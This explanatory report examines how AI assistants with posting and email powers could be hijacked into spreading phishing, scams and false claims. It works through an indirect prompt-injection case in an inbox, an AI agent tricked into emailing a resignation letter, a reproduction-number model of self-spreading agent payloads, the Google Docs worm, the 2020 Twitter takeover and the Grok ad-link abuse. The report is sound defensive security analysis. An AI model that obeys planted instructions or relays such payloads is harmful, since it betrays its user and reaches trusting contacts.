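# How trusted platform assistants could become distribution channels for harmful content

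## What makes an assistant a distribution channel

A platform assistant is an AI system that answers people or acts for them under a platform's name. Early assistants only replied to the person typing. Many can now post, send email, message a user's contacts and recommend products or pages, so whoever controls what such an assistant says or sends can reach the same people it can. A hijack is when someone gains that control without authorization from the assistant's operator or user.

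In a hypothetical case, Maria runs a small accounting practice and has connected an assistant to her work email. She approved a permission screen that lets the assistant read her inbox and write to her contacts without having her password, which security engineers call delegated access. One morning a stranger sends her a message. Most of it is a routine enquiry about fees, but one part tells the assistant to send every contact a short, friendly note with a link to a page that steals passwords. When Maria asks for a summary of her new mail, the assistant reads the message and follows the instruction, and 400 clients receive the note from Maria's own address.

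The link is the payload, the harmful thing delivered. A payload could also be a file, a false claim or a further instruction. The planted text is a prompt injection, which is text that an assistant encounters while working and wrongly follows as an instruction. This injection is "indirect" because it arrived in an email, and the same term applies to one in a web page, a file or the result of another tool. Maria's clients could not tell this attack from account takeover, an older crime in which someone gains unauthorised control of a real person's or organisation's account. It differs because nobody logged in as Maria.

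*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a simulated task in which planted text tells an agent (an assistant that can take actions through other software) to email everyone the user is due to meet. Each email is personalised and contains a link presented as meeting notes. The testers frequently got the agent to follow malicious instructions of this kind. They used a model from October 2024, so the result doesn't show how often a current assistant would comply.

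The same 400 emails could go out without a hijack. Maria might order the mailing herself, which would be misuse by the assistant's own user, or the assistant might botch a harmless request with no attacker involved. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) similarly separates attacks through hostile data, backdoors deliberately placed in a model, and harmful behaviour by uncompromised models. It leaves the misuse of agents for cyberattacks outside its scope. Its examples of the third category are models that pursue the wrong objective. A reply from Princeton researchers, *RFC AI Agent Security*, argues that unreliability belongs in that category too, because the same agent given the same task under identical conditions frequently produces different outcomes.

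These distinctions matter most for prevention, and much less once the messages are going out. Training a model to ignore planted text won't stop a user who wants to send spam, and a hijack will get past a check of the user's identity because the assistant is working with a real user's permission.

### Estimating the harm

Reach is the number of people or systems to which an assistant can deliver something in a given time. A simple estimate of harm multiplies it by two other quantities:

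people harmed ≈ people reached per hour × share who act on the message × hours until someone stops it

The share who act depends heavily on whether recipients trust the apparent sender. The numbers in this comparison are invented:

| Sender | People reached per hour | Share who act | Hours until stopped | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 2,000 | 1% | 3 | 60 |
| Trusted | 400 | 10% | 6 | 240 |

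The trusted sender does four times the harm even though it works at a fifth of the speed. It is also an assumption that the trusted sender operates for longer, but a fair one, because mail filters and people are slower to suspect an address they know.

*Social Phishing* measured the effect of trust in a 2005 experiment. Researchers sent students at Indiana University a harmless imitation of a phishing email. When it appeared to come from a friend, 72% followed the link and entered their university password, compared with 16% when it came from an unknown person with a university address. That address may have raised the lower figure, so the gap between a friend and a complete outsider could be wider. Because the students were aged 18 to 24 and the experiment is two decades old, the ratio of 4.5 between the two rates is a better guide than the 72%.

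Real attacks have much lower yields. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) searched 113 million emails from 92 organisations for phishing sent from hijacked employee accounts. They found 154 such accounts, which had written to 101,276 people. Among the attackers who went on to capture further accounts, the median yield was one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted. This is lower partly because Ho and colleagues counted a success only when the newly captured account sent phishing emails of its own, while the Indiana researchers counted everyone who entered a valid password. Only 7% of incidents involved content specific to the recipient or the organisation. An assistant that has already read the mailbox could tailor every message with almost no extra effort, so yields from mostly generic phishing may underestimate what it could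 achieve.

A message can also gain credibility from the assistant that delivers it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI-written summaries had more influence on participants who trusted AI more.

Time is harder to define, because "stopped" can mean that the messages stop going out or that the link stops working. The Indiana researchers delivered all their emails within three minutes, but the responses came in over days, with 70% of the successful logins in the first 12 hours. After ten minutes it was too late to halt the sending, but disabling the link would still have protected everyone who had not yet opened the message. Similarly, Maria's assistant can message 400 contacts almost at once. After that, the number of people reached stops growing, and what matters is how long the link stays active.

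The estimate also helps identify where controls can act. A rate limit, which caps how many actions an account or system can take in a given time, reduces the number of people reached per hour and gives someone more time to notice. An outbound review, in which software or a person checks a message or action before it leaves the assistant, can stop the payload from reaching anyone.

### Four routes to control

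The most direct route is through the operator's staff tools and settings. The most important setting is the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives an assistant before any conversation. Someone who can edit it can change every conversation at once, and doesn't need to disguise the altered instructions because they sit where the legitimate ones would. Getting access is the hard part, since it requires a staff login or help from someone who has one.

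Almost anyone can write content that an assistant will read. The stranger in Maria's case needed only her email address. For a browser agent, the places where malicious instructions could be hidden are practically endless. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. Text on a popular page can reach every assistant that visits it, while an email reaches one inbox.

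An attacker can also tamper with stored data, such as the notes an assistant keeps between conversations or the ratings, reviews and links that determine what a search engine or recommender puts first. A false entry in either keeps having an effect after the message that planted it is gone, so stopping it takes weeks instead of hours. This route often begins with the previous one, when an assistant reads a planted instruction and saves it.

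Finally, many assistants share software, such as a model, a plug-in, or a hosting service. One flaw in a multi-tenant service, which serves many customers (tenants), may expose all of them. Shared software can give a failure a very wide blast radius, the largest set of people and systems it can affect before someone stops it. A backdoor in a widely used model can have the same effect.

OWASP (2025), a software security foundation, makes finer distinctions in its list of ten risks for AI agents. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, "agent goal hijack" covers malicious content that alters what an agent is trying to do. Separate entries cover poisoned memory and a compromised supply chain of tools, prompts and plug-ins. The operator's staff tools fit the list less neatly. Because the list is about agents, the closest entry, identity and privilege abuse, concerns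 credentials that the agent inherits rather than an employee's stolen login, though a stolen login can be just as dangerous for the people receiving the messages.

### How prompt injection works

In Maria's case the sequence runs as follows.

1. The assistant's software assembles an input for the language model, made up of the system prompt and Maria's request for a summary.
2. The model replies with a request to fetch the new mail, and the software fetches it.
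3. The software adds the text of those emails, including the stranger's, to the same input.
4. The model continues from everything it now has. If the planted passage reads enough like a legitimate order, the continuation may be a command to email the contacts.
5. The software carries out the command. It checks whether the assistant has permission to send mail, and finds that Maria granted it.

The problem arises without any software malfunctioning, because a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with an older weakness in databases. Attackers used to type commands into ordinary web forms, and the database behind the form would run them. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's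 text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives instructions and data as one stream. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", a variation on security engineers' term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

Developers label each part of the input as coming from the operator, the user or an outside source, and they train models to give those parts different authority. The labels help, but they don't fully prevent confusion between sources. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, even when the label contradicts it.

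OpenAI built an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in its browser agent. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated it as authoritative and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI used the discovery to strengthen the agent, but still expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved.

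The planted text is hard to filter out. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the manipulation of people, so detecting them is much like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company's engineers look instead at what an attacker needs, which is a "source" (a way to influence the system) and a "sink" (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Maria's assistant supplied both, because it read mail from strangers and could write to her clients.

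Removing the assistant's ability to send messages would protect the clients, but Maria would still read its summaries, and attackers have started to target summaries like these. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) reported no significant adoption of prompt injection by attackers. Eleven months later, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described a phishing campaign whose emails carried a conventional lure for the human recipient and hidden instructions that could lead an assistant summarising the inbox to present the email as legitimate or urgent. The campaign is good evidence that criminals are trying the technique but only weak evidence of how often it works, and Barracuda, the security company that analysed the campaign, did not say how widespread it was.

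### When a message spreads by itself

So far the damage ends with the clients who click, but it could spread further if the payload is itself an instruction and some clients have assistants that read it and forward it. *Agent Security RFI*, another reply to CAISI's request, from the Center for a New American Security, notes that older chatbots were isolated because a person had to copy text from one to another. Agents can take each other's output as input, and a compromised agent can pass hostile text along or leave it in memory that other agents share.

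Whether such a message dies out or takes off depends on its reproduction number, the average number of new carriers that each carrier produces:

reproduction number = onward deliveries × chance that a new carrier reads each one × chance that this carrier passes it on

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each hijacked assistant sends 200 messages, other assistants read 5% of them, and 5% of those readers pass the message on. The reproduction number is 200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5. A hundred hijacked assistants produce 50 more, those produce 25, and the total never goes above 200. If both percentages double, the reproduction number becomes 2. The hundred then produce 200 more, those produce 400, and the tenth round alone adds more than 100,000.

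The threshold is 1 because at that value each carrier produces exactly one new carrier. Below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and above 1, each round is larger until the message runs short of new carriers or somebody intervenes. An intervention can work without making any assistant harder to fool. In the second example, capping each assistant at 80 messages lowers the number from 2 to 0.8.

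The hijacked work accounts provide a real value for comparison. Ho and colleagues traced at least 23 new takeovers to their 154 accounts, or about 0.15 per account. This is surely an undercount, because they could not see takeovers at outside organisations, where more than half of the recipients were. Even so, the true figure would reach 1 only if they had missed about 85% of the takeovers. Each takeover also required a person to open an email, believe it and type in a password. An assistant that reads all incoming mail opens every message without that delay, and whether it passes the message on depends on how well it resists planted text.

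## The Google Docs worm of May 2017

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began receiving emails that appeared to be from people they knew, inviting them to open a shared Google Doc. The link led to an app that was called Google Docs but had no connection to the real service. The app asked for access to the user's account and, if the user agreed, sent the same message to their contacts, according to Google's *Protecting you against phishing*.

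The app used OAuth, the standard behind most permission screens of this kind. The user signs in with Google, and Google lists the permissions the app requests. If the user agrees, Google gives the app a token, a string of characters that gives it access to the approved parts of the account. The app never sees the password. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that this app requested permission to "Read, send, delete, and manage" email and to manage contacts. Maria's assistant would need most of the same permissions.

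### Why checking the link didn't help

Checking a page's address before typing a password, the usual advice about phishing, did not help on 3 May because the page really was Google's. Checking the sender did not help either, because the email came from the contact's real account. *OAUTH phishing against Google Docs* (Zdrnja, 2017), a report from the same afternoon, pointed out that the permission screen showed the developer's details only if the reader clicked on the words "Google Docs". Two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, made no difference (as Cloudmark noted), because the person logging in was the account's owner.

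Recipients could have noticed that the visible "To" line held a throwaway address, with their own hidden in the blind copy field, and that the app asked for permission to delete mail, which a document editor has no obvious reason to do. But they had little cause to look closely. One commenter on Zdrnja's report worked at a college where it was exam week. Students there often handed in work as shared documents, and some staff had received the message from actual students. Another commenter suspected that years of pressing "allow" for every app on a phone had made the permission screen look routine.

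Google had known about the weakness for years. Vice reported that a researcher, Andre DeMarre, described the trick on a public mailing list in October 2011 and warned that such an app might send links from its victims' accounts and become "a sort of worm". DeMarre said he reported it to Google in 2012 and suggested checking that an app's name matched the web address of the company behind it. By his account, Google paid him a modest bounty but declined to add the check, preferring to detect impostors and react to them.

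### How many people, and for how long

Google said the worm affected fewer than 0.1% of users. Gizmodo's *Everything You Need to Know About This Week's Massive Phishing Worm* shows where the widely repeated figure of "over a million" came from: Gmail had more than a billion users, and 0.1% of that is more than a million. But Google gave 0.1% as an upper limit, so the real number could be much lower.

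It is also unclear whom Google counted as affected. Its blog post mentions re-securing the affected accounts, which suggests it counted people who had clicked "allow". But a notice to business customers from Google's G Suite team describes the affected users as people who received the email. Vice wrote that around a million people had given up access to their accounts, which is the most alarming interpretation of the figure.

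The attack's duration depends on the starting point used. According to its notice, Google measured "within an hour" from when it became aware of the attack. Members of its security team said on Reddit that the app was disabled about 30 minutes after the first report. Cisco Talos saw the emails arrive over roughly two hours. Kerner (2017) reports in *Google Docs Phishing Attack Tricks Unsuspecting Users to Click* that Google acknowledged the problem on Twitter at 1:08 p.m. Pacific time and said it was fixed at 3:20. However, in a report last updated at 12:54, Zdrnja had already noted that most of the attacker's sites were down and that Gmail was putting a warning on the emails. Google therefore probably spent much of the time between the two tweets on clean-up.

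For a while, at least, the worm's reproduction number must have been well above 1. The worm sent its message to every contact of each new victim, so with 200 contacts (an invented figure) it would grow if more than one in 200 granted it access. At the median yield that Ho and colleagues found for successful hijackers of work accounts, it would have needed more than 542 contacts per victim to keep spreading. Some address books are that large, but it seems more likely that a click on "allow" was easier to get than a password. Google's statements don't include the figures needed to confirm this.

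### Revoking the permissions

Google could end the attack centrally because the victims had all authorised what was in effect the same fake app. It disabled the malicious apps and the accounts behind them, revoked every permission users had granted to the apps, took down the fake pages, and sent warnings through Gmail and Safe Browsing, its service for flagging dangerous sites. Disabling the apps stopped the worm from sending more emails and made those already in inboxes far less dangerous, because people who opened them later could no longer authorise the app.

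Stolen passwords take longer to deal with, because each victim has to choose a new one. In this case, as Cisco Talos warned, a new password would have had no immediate effect, because the token works without it. A victim acting alone had to remove the app in the account settings.

Google responded quickly in large part because the attack was so conspicuous. A Google employee saw it on Reddit, according to SecureWorld, and public reports also led Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, to block the attacker's domains. Vice argued that the worm's wide spread helped to end it, because it reached major media companies that reported it at once. The preparations had attracted no such attention, although Zscaler found that the attacker's ten domains had all been registered on 22 April, eleven days before the attack.

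The app had permission to read entire mailboxes, and revoking its access couldn't undo anything it had already read. Google's investigation found that the app had used only contact information, according to a press statement that Fordham University (2017) reproduced. A purported copy of the source code, which Gizmodo mentions, also suggests the program was built simply to spread. If so, people's mail stayed private because the attacker wasn't interested in it.

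### Changes to app review

Eight days after the attack, *Updating developer identity guidelines and registration processes to protect users* (Agarwal, 2017) announced closer checks for misleading app names and a new risk assessment. Some apps would need a manual review, which Google hoped to finish in three to seven business days. Until the review was finished, users would see an error message instead of the permission screen. In July Google (2017) replaced the error message with a warning that the app was unverified. eWeek's *Google Strengthens Protections Against Unverified Web Apps* reported that users could get past the warning by typing "continue". This weaker barrier was meant partly to let developers test their apps without waiting for a review.

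Google later added further restrictions. In *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem*, Wen (2018) announced that the company would limit access to consumers' Gmail data to certain types of app and tell developers to request only the access their features needed. Developers also had to submit their apps for review by February 2019, or Google would revoke the permissions users had already granted. From July 2019, Google blocked new installs of unverified apps in organisations by default, although people who had already installed one could keep using it (Google, 2019).

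Google's cap on new users would have limited the worm more than any other rule. Under Google's *Unverified apps*, an app that shows the warning screen can have 100 new users in total. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the count covers the whole life of the developer's project and nobody can reset it. If those 100 users had 200 contacts each, the message could still reach 20,000 people, but the worm would stop there unless the attacker had another project ready. An attacker would need 10,000 projects to get permission from a million people.

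How thoroughly Google reviews an app depends on the data the app requests. Full access to a mailbox is "restricted" and requires a review of about six weeks and a security assessment every year. Permission only to send mail is "sensitive", with an expected review time of ten business days. This distinction makes sense for privacy, but it gives a lighter review to the permission that lets an app spread spam. The rule is partly defensible because an app that can only send mail still has to get its list of recipients from somewhere.

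### Evidence on known senders

The worm's success suggests that people trust messages from their contacts, but there was no comparison group. *Social Phishing*, a study by Tom Jagatic and colleagues, had one. Its phishing message succeeded with 349 of 487 students (72%) when it appeared to come from a friend, and with 15 of 94 (16%) when it came from a stranger. The stranger group was small, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 9% to 23%, compared with 68% to 76% for the friend group. Even if the true rates were 68% and 23%, a friend's name would have nearly tripled the success rate. Both groups received the same message, so the apparent sender is the likely cause of the difference.

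The researchers identified students' friends from public social network pages and forged those friends' addresses, without hijacking anyone's account. Most students who received a message that appeared to come from a friend gave their passwords, although checking the link would have shown that the login page was not on a university site. Because of a programming error, 260 students received a forwarded message that they had supposedly written themselves, and 53% of them still gave their passwords.

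The experiment doesn't show how often people in general fall for such messages, because the researchers picked students with plenty of public information about them. It also asked for passwords, whereas the worm used a permission screen, which may fool more or fewer people. Jagatic and colleagues suggested digitally signed email as a defence, since a forged message would lack the friend's signature. A signature that the mail provider adds automatically would not have stopped the worm, because its messages came from the friend's real account.

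Grier, Thomas and colleagues (2010), in *@spam*, measured spam on Twitter over one month in early 2010. They divided the clicks on spam links by reach (tweets multiplied by followers) and got a rate of 0.13%. Earlier research had found 0.003% to 0.006% for spam email, so the Twitter rate was roughly 20 to 40 times higher. Of the 245,000 links with click data, 97.7% received no clicks, and the rest received more than 1.6 million in total.

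Trust in the sender is only one possible reason for the gap. Twitter had no spam filter at the time, and more than 80% of the spam links were shortened, which hid where they led. The click rate also combines hijacked accounts with accounts that spammers had created, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using a stolen account. The 0.13% and the 72% aren't comparable either, because clicking a link is a much smaller step than giving up a password.

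Grier and colleagues also estimated that up to 80% of the accounts sending spam were compromised, though the share of spam messages that came from compromised accounts could be quite different. The researchers looked for accounts that posted at suspiciously regular times or kept repeating the same text. They treated accounts that showed neither pattern as real people's accounts that someone else had taken over. A careful spammer could avoid both patterns, so the true share may be lower than 80%. More direct evidence came when the researchers gave a fake account's password to a phishing site. The account was soon advertising phishing and other scams, using links that more than 20,000 other users had also tweeted.

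In *Consequences of Connectivity* (2014), Thomas, Li and colleagues tracked how account hijacking spread on Twitter and identified 14 million hijacked accounts over ten months of 2013. A user connected to 20 hijacked accounts was ten times as likely to be hijacked as a user connected to one. Some of that difference could arise because friends have similar habits, not because hijacking spread between them. Only 30% of victims appeared on the first day of an outbreak, so stopping one within 24 hours could have spared the other 70%. The Google Docs worm left much less time to respond, because the app emailed a victim's contacts as soon as it had permission.

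### The comparison with AI agents

A request to read and send mail was a warning sign when it came from a document editor, but it is normal for an email assistant, and users who refuse it can't use much of the product. Connecting apps to accounts was already becoming routine in 2017, when Cisco counted more than 275,000 apps with OAuth access to major cloud services, up from 5,500 three years earlier.

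Most of Google's changes guard against malicious apps. A hijacked assistant can be a legitimate app that has passed review, so its users see no warning screen and the 100-user cap doesn't apply. The attacker doesn't have to persuade Maria to grant access, because she did that when she set the assistant up. Attackers can also bypass the assistant and steal tokens from the company that holds them. Trend Micro describes an intrusion that began with a malware infection at the company Context.ai in about February 2026. The attackers used Context.ai's Google Workspace tokens to get into the internal systems of Vercel, a hosting company. They were after data, but a token that allows sending would be just as useful to a spammer.

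Revoking access would still stop an attack through a hijacked assistant, but it would be more disruptive than disabling the fake Google Docs app, which nobody needed. Cutting off a popular assistant would interrupt the work of every customer who relied on it, so its operator has a reason to wait for more evidence while the messages keep going out. Revoking access only for the affected users would cause less disruption, provided the operator can tell who they are.

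The other difference is that an agent could write a different message to each person. The worm sent everyone the same invitation, so once Gmail could recognise one copy, it could put a warning on the rest. An agent that has read Maria's mailbox could mention an unpaid invoice to one client and a tax deadline to another. Filters could still block a link that all the messages shared, but they would have much less repeated text to match. We can't tell from Jagatic's experiment or Grier's measurements whether tailored messages would also persuade more people, because Jagatic's two groups received the same text and Grier's click rate doesn't separate tailored messages from generic ones. The worm spread well enough with a generic message and a familiar name. An attacker might gain more from the extra time than from better persuasion, since varied messages sent slowly are less likely to be widely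 discussed on Reddit within the hour.

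## The Twitter takeover of July 2020

On 15 July 2020, attackers posted from the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and Apple after getting into the tools that Twitter's staff used to manage accounts. Unlike the victims of the Google Docs worm, who each had to press "allow", the account owners had made no mistake. The most detailed descriptions of the attack come from US criminal complaints and an October 2020 report by the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates some of the cryptocurrency companies whose Twitter accounts the attackers used.

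### From a phone call to the staff tools

The attack began on the afternoon of 14 July with phone calls to several Twitter employees, according to the DFS findings quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*. The callers claimed they were from Twitter's IT help desk and were following up on a problem with the virtual private network (VPN), which connects staff at home to internal systems. The story was plausible because Twitter had switched to remote work in March and its staff often had VPN trouble.

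Epstein Becker Green's *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack* reports that the callers then sent employees to a copy of the VPN login page at a similar address. As an employee typed a name and password there, the attackers entered them on the real page, which sent a request to the employee's phone to confirm the login. Some employees confirmed it because they believed they were logging in. A physical security key would have offered better protection, because it checks the site's address and won't respond to a copy.

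Four employees gave up their login details, according to a summary of the report by Cooley (2020) of New York University School of Law. Some of the first employees the attackers deceived had no control over users' accounts, but their logins gave the attackers access to Twitter's internal websites. The attackers used those sites to learn which other employees to target for access to the account tools, according to Dark Reading's *Twitter Hack Analysis Drives Calls for Greater Security Regulation*.

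### Selling usernames, then posting the scam

The central figure, a 17-year-old who called himself "Kirk" online, started by selling accounts. He told buyers that he worked for Twitter and sent pictures of the staff tool as proof. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2020) against one of his brokers describes the trade. Between about 7:16 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time on 15 July, the broker and Kirk discussed taking over at least fifty usernames, mostly rare ones such as @L and @w. The broker advertised a change of the email address on any account for $250, and direct access for $2,500 to $3,000. Kirk later told investigators that he and his partners had earned about $40,000 this way, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2021) against another defendant.

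That afternoon the attackers moved on to famous accounts, where they posted promises to double any bitcoin sent to a given address. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) says the attackers targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the stored data of seven. The main bitcoin address received 415 transfers worth about $117,500, two others received about $6,700 in 100 transfers, and nobody got any money back.

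The hijacked accounts had millions of followers, so only a tiny share paid. Even with an audience of only one million, 415 payments would mean one for every 2,400 people. Coinbase, Square, Gemini and Bitstamp, cryptocurrency companies supervised by DFS, blocked thousands of transactions, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020). Some customers may have tried more than once, so the number of people protected may be lower, but the blocked attempts clearly outnumbered the successful payments. The companies could block them because the victims were all sending money to the same few addresses, much as the worm's victims had all authorised the same app.

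The scam ran for at least an hour and a half. A screenshot in the 2021 complaint shows Musk's account posting at 4:17 p.m., apparently in Eastern time, and Fortune (2020) puts Twitter's first public notice at 5:45. A verified weather office in Illinois was still posting at 5:49, so Twitter's halt on posting began no earlier than that.

By that measure Twitter was fairly quick, but Kirk and his broker had begun discussing takeovers more than ten hours before the first notice. As with the worm, the attackers' most profitable step was also the one most likely to get them caught, because anyone could see a bitcoin offer on Elon Musk's page, while a stolen username mainly bothers its owner. The bitcoin payments then helped investigators identify two of the hackers, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Individuals Charged For Alleged Roles In Twitter Hack* announced charges about two weeks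 later.

### Why users' own settings did not protect them

A strong password and two-factor login protect against a stranger who tries to log in as the user. But Kirk could use the staff tools to change the email address on an account, and the attackers could then reset the password, however strong the old one was.

Twitter did not explain how the attackers dealt with accounts that used two-factor login. But a support team needs a way to let a user back in after they lose both their password and their phone. Anyone who controls that procedure can use it on any account, and the user can't turn it off.

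Employees can misuse such access without any outside attacker. Forkast reports that in 2019 the US Department of Justice charged two former Twitter employees with collecting the phone numbers and IP addresses of Saudi dissidents for the Saudi authorities. The two men allegedly used access that Twitter had given them, so better protection against phishing would not have helped, but limits on which records each employee could open might have.

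### The halt on verified accounts

Twitter gave a blue check mark to "verified" accounts, whose owners had proved their identity. While it investigated the attack, Twitter stopped these accounts from posting, prevented many users from changing their passwords, and locked accounts whose passwords had recently changed. The company said it wanted to keep the scam from spreading and the attackers from taking over more accounts.

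Engadget's *Twitter temporarily disabled tweets from verified accounts* (2020) reported that verified users could still retweet (repeat another account's post) during the halt and that unverified accounts worked normally. NBC News got around the halt by posting from a temporary account and retweeting those posts from its verified account. An attacker who still held a celebrity's account could have promoted a scam in the same way.

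The halt also blocked public weather warnings. The National Weather Service office in Lincoln, Illinois, which had over 17,000 followers, sent no original posts between 4:49 and 7:38 p.m. local time, according to WGLT's *Twitter Hack Response Takes Out Weather Service Account During Tornado Scare*. Tornado warnings were in effect during that period, and people reported tornadoes between Gridley and Chenoa. Fox News reported that a meteorologist in Atlanta said his office's automated warnings could not go out either.

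Other channels made up for much of the disruption. The Lincoln office retweeted warnings from another weather service account, and its website, Facebook page and wireless alerts still worked. During the storm, the office's Chris Miller told The Daily Beast, for *Twitter Lockdown Blocked Illinois National Weather Service From Sending Vital Updates*, that a storm chaser was passing on further updates. Miller warned that anyone who relied on Twitter alone had "a single point of failure". Illinois had five tornado reports that day, with minor damage and, partly through luck, no deaths or injuries.

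The check mark was a poor way to decide whom to silence. It identified the accounts that scammers most wanted, but many of them also posted emergency information. Twitter could have exempted weather offices, but that would have been risky while the attackers might still have had access to the staff tools, because a false tornado warning from a real weather office could do far more harm than a bitcoin scam.

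Most verified accounts could post again by about 8:31 p.m. Eastern time, less than three hours after the halt began. But on 30 July Twitter was still restricting its employees' access to internal tools, which slowed its account support and its handling of reported posts.

### The false Associated Press report of 2013

Exchanges could block the address to which the bitcoin scam told people to send money, but a false claim can spread without an address, link or file to block. On 23 April 2013, at 1:07 p.m. Eastern time, someone who had hijacked the Associated Press (AP) account used it to post a false report of two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The account had nearly two million followers. Phishing attempts on AP's corporate network had preceded the attack.

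*Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (MPR News, 2013) reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554. The S&P 500 lost more than $136 billion in value within seconds, according to *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015). Gambini quotes the media scholar Tero Karppi, who warned that the consequences can be unpredictable when software analyses Twitter and makes decisions faster than people can respond.

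Markets were back to normal after about five minutes, according to GlobalPost's *Dow plunges after AP Twitter account hacked* (2016). The $136 billion was therefore a brief paper loss and a poor measure of the harm. People who sold during the dip had lasting losses, while those who bought from them gained.

Corrections probably did more than the post's removal to bring prices back. Prices had already risen again when Twitter suspended the account, after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, so removal can't explain the recovery. AP's staff disclosed the hijack within ten minutes, and the White House press secretary said the president was fine. Traders could also check AP's news wire, where the report never appeared, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* pointed out.

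Under a halt like the one in 2020, AP could have used any verified account it still controlled to retweet a denial, but not to write one. A halt can therefore slow the correction of a false claim as well as stop the claim itself.

### What carries over to assistants

A control plane is the internal system that staff use to manage a whole service. Attackers used a handful of stolen logins to Twitter's control plane to post as Obama, Apple and Coinbase, each of which had built its own audience and trust. An attacker who gained similar access to a company that runs assistants for a bank, a clinic and an airline could reach the customers of all three, who would think the messages came from an organisation they knew.

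An attacker with access to an assistant's control plane could also spread harmful content faster than the Twitter attackers, who had to take over accounts one by one and targeted 130 in about a day. If many assistants share a system prompt, one edit changes all of them. Altered instructions have since affected Grok, the assistant on X (formerly Twitter).

Such a change might be harder to notice. Musk's followers all saw the same public post, but an assistant usually answers one person at a time, and its wording varies. The White House could deny the false AP report within minutes because everyone could read it. A similar claim from an assistant could reach thousands of people in separate conversations before anyone compared the answers.

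An operator who noticed the attack would have to choose, as Twitter did, between leaving the attacker a channel and cutting off people who needed the service. The operator could shut off only part of the service, for example by stopping the assistant from sending messages while it continued to answer questions. That would be less disruptive, but it wouldn't help if the answers themselves were false.

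### The regulator's recommendations

DFS blamed weak internal controls for much of the attackers' success. Twitter had been without a chief information security officer for seven months, and DFS judged the company's access controls and security monitoring inadequate. It also found that Twitter had added no significant protections against the risks of remote work.

DFS proposed a council that would designate some social media companies as "systemically important", as a US council already does for large financial institutions. The council would consider a company's reach and how misuse of its platform could affect society. An expert agency would then supervise the designated companies and could run "stress tests" of how well they withstood cyberattacks and election interference. DFS suggested starting from its own rules for financial companies, which require access controls, monitoring and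 incident response, but wanted stricter rules for social media. Sullivan & Cromwell noted that the plan would apparently need legislation and that the report gave little detail on what the new rules would require.

DFS cited the cryptocurrency companies that had blocked payments to the attackers as evidence that regulation works. But those companies had a few fixed addresses to block, while Twitter had to find out which of its own employees' logins it could still trust. Their success doesn't show that the same rules would have kept the attackers out of Twitter.

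Better access controls and monitoring would still address the main weakness, since they limit who can reach the control plane and help a company notice misuse. A cap on how many accounts each employee could reset in a day would reduce the number of victims, but an attacker could use every reset on the most famous accounts. Requiring a second employee to approve changes to those accounts would be more useful, because one stolen login would no longer be enough. The same rule could apply to edits to an assistant's system prompt.

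DFS designed its proposal for social media companies, so it might not cover a firm that only supplied assistants to other businesses, however many people that firm reached. Tighter limits on staff access would not have protected Maria's clients either, because the stranger who wrote to her never needed the operator's tools.

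## Grok on X: attackers' links and altered instructions

Grok, an assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own public account on X. Users summon it by tagging @grok in a reply, often to ask whether a post is accurate. It often answers in a public post of under 450 characters, according to PolitiFact. Anyone who can influence an answer can therefore reach other X users through it, whereas Maria's assistant had to send emails to reach anyone else.

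### Links in promoted posts

X allows text, images and video in promoted posts but bars links, which makes malicious advertising harder. In early September 2025 Nati Tal, head of the security research group Guardio Labs, reported that scammers were using Grok to get around the ban. They promoted sexual videos as bait and put a link in the small "From:" field below the player, which X apparently did not scan. Then they replied to the post and asked Grok where the video came from. Grok read the field and published the link in its answer, according to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections*.

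The question was ordinary and Grok's answer was correct. The field contained no instructions, so this was not a prompt injection like the one in Maria's inbox, and a model that ignored every planted instruction would still have posted the link. Andrew Bolster of the software security company Black Duck did describe it as a kind of injection, in SecureWorld's *Hackers Exploit Grok AI to Spread Malware Through Promoted Ads* (2025). He placed Grok among systems with a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. But this scheme used no private data and needed only a field that strangers could fill in and an account that would repeat the contents in public.

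Grok's reply was more useful to the scammers than a reply they posted themselves. Grok is X's own assistant, X treats its account as trusted, and its reply appeared under a post that the scammers had paid to spread. Tal added that a link from such an account can improve a site's reputation and search ranking, which would help the scammers even after the advertisement stopped running. These advantages are plausible, but Tal did not compare Grok's replies with the same link from an unknown account, so the size of the effect is unclear.

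### Impressions are not victims

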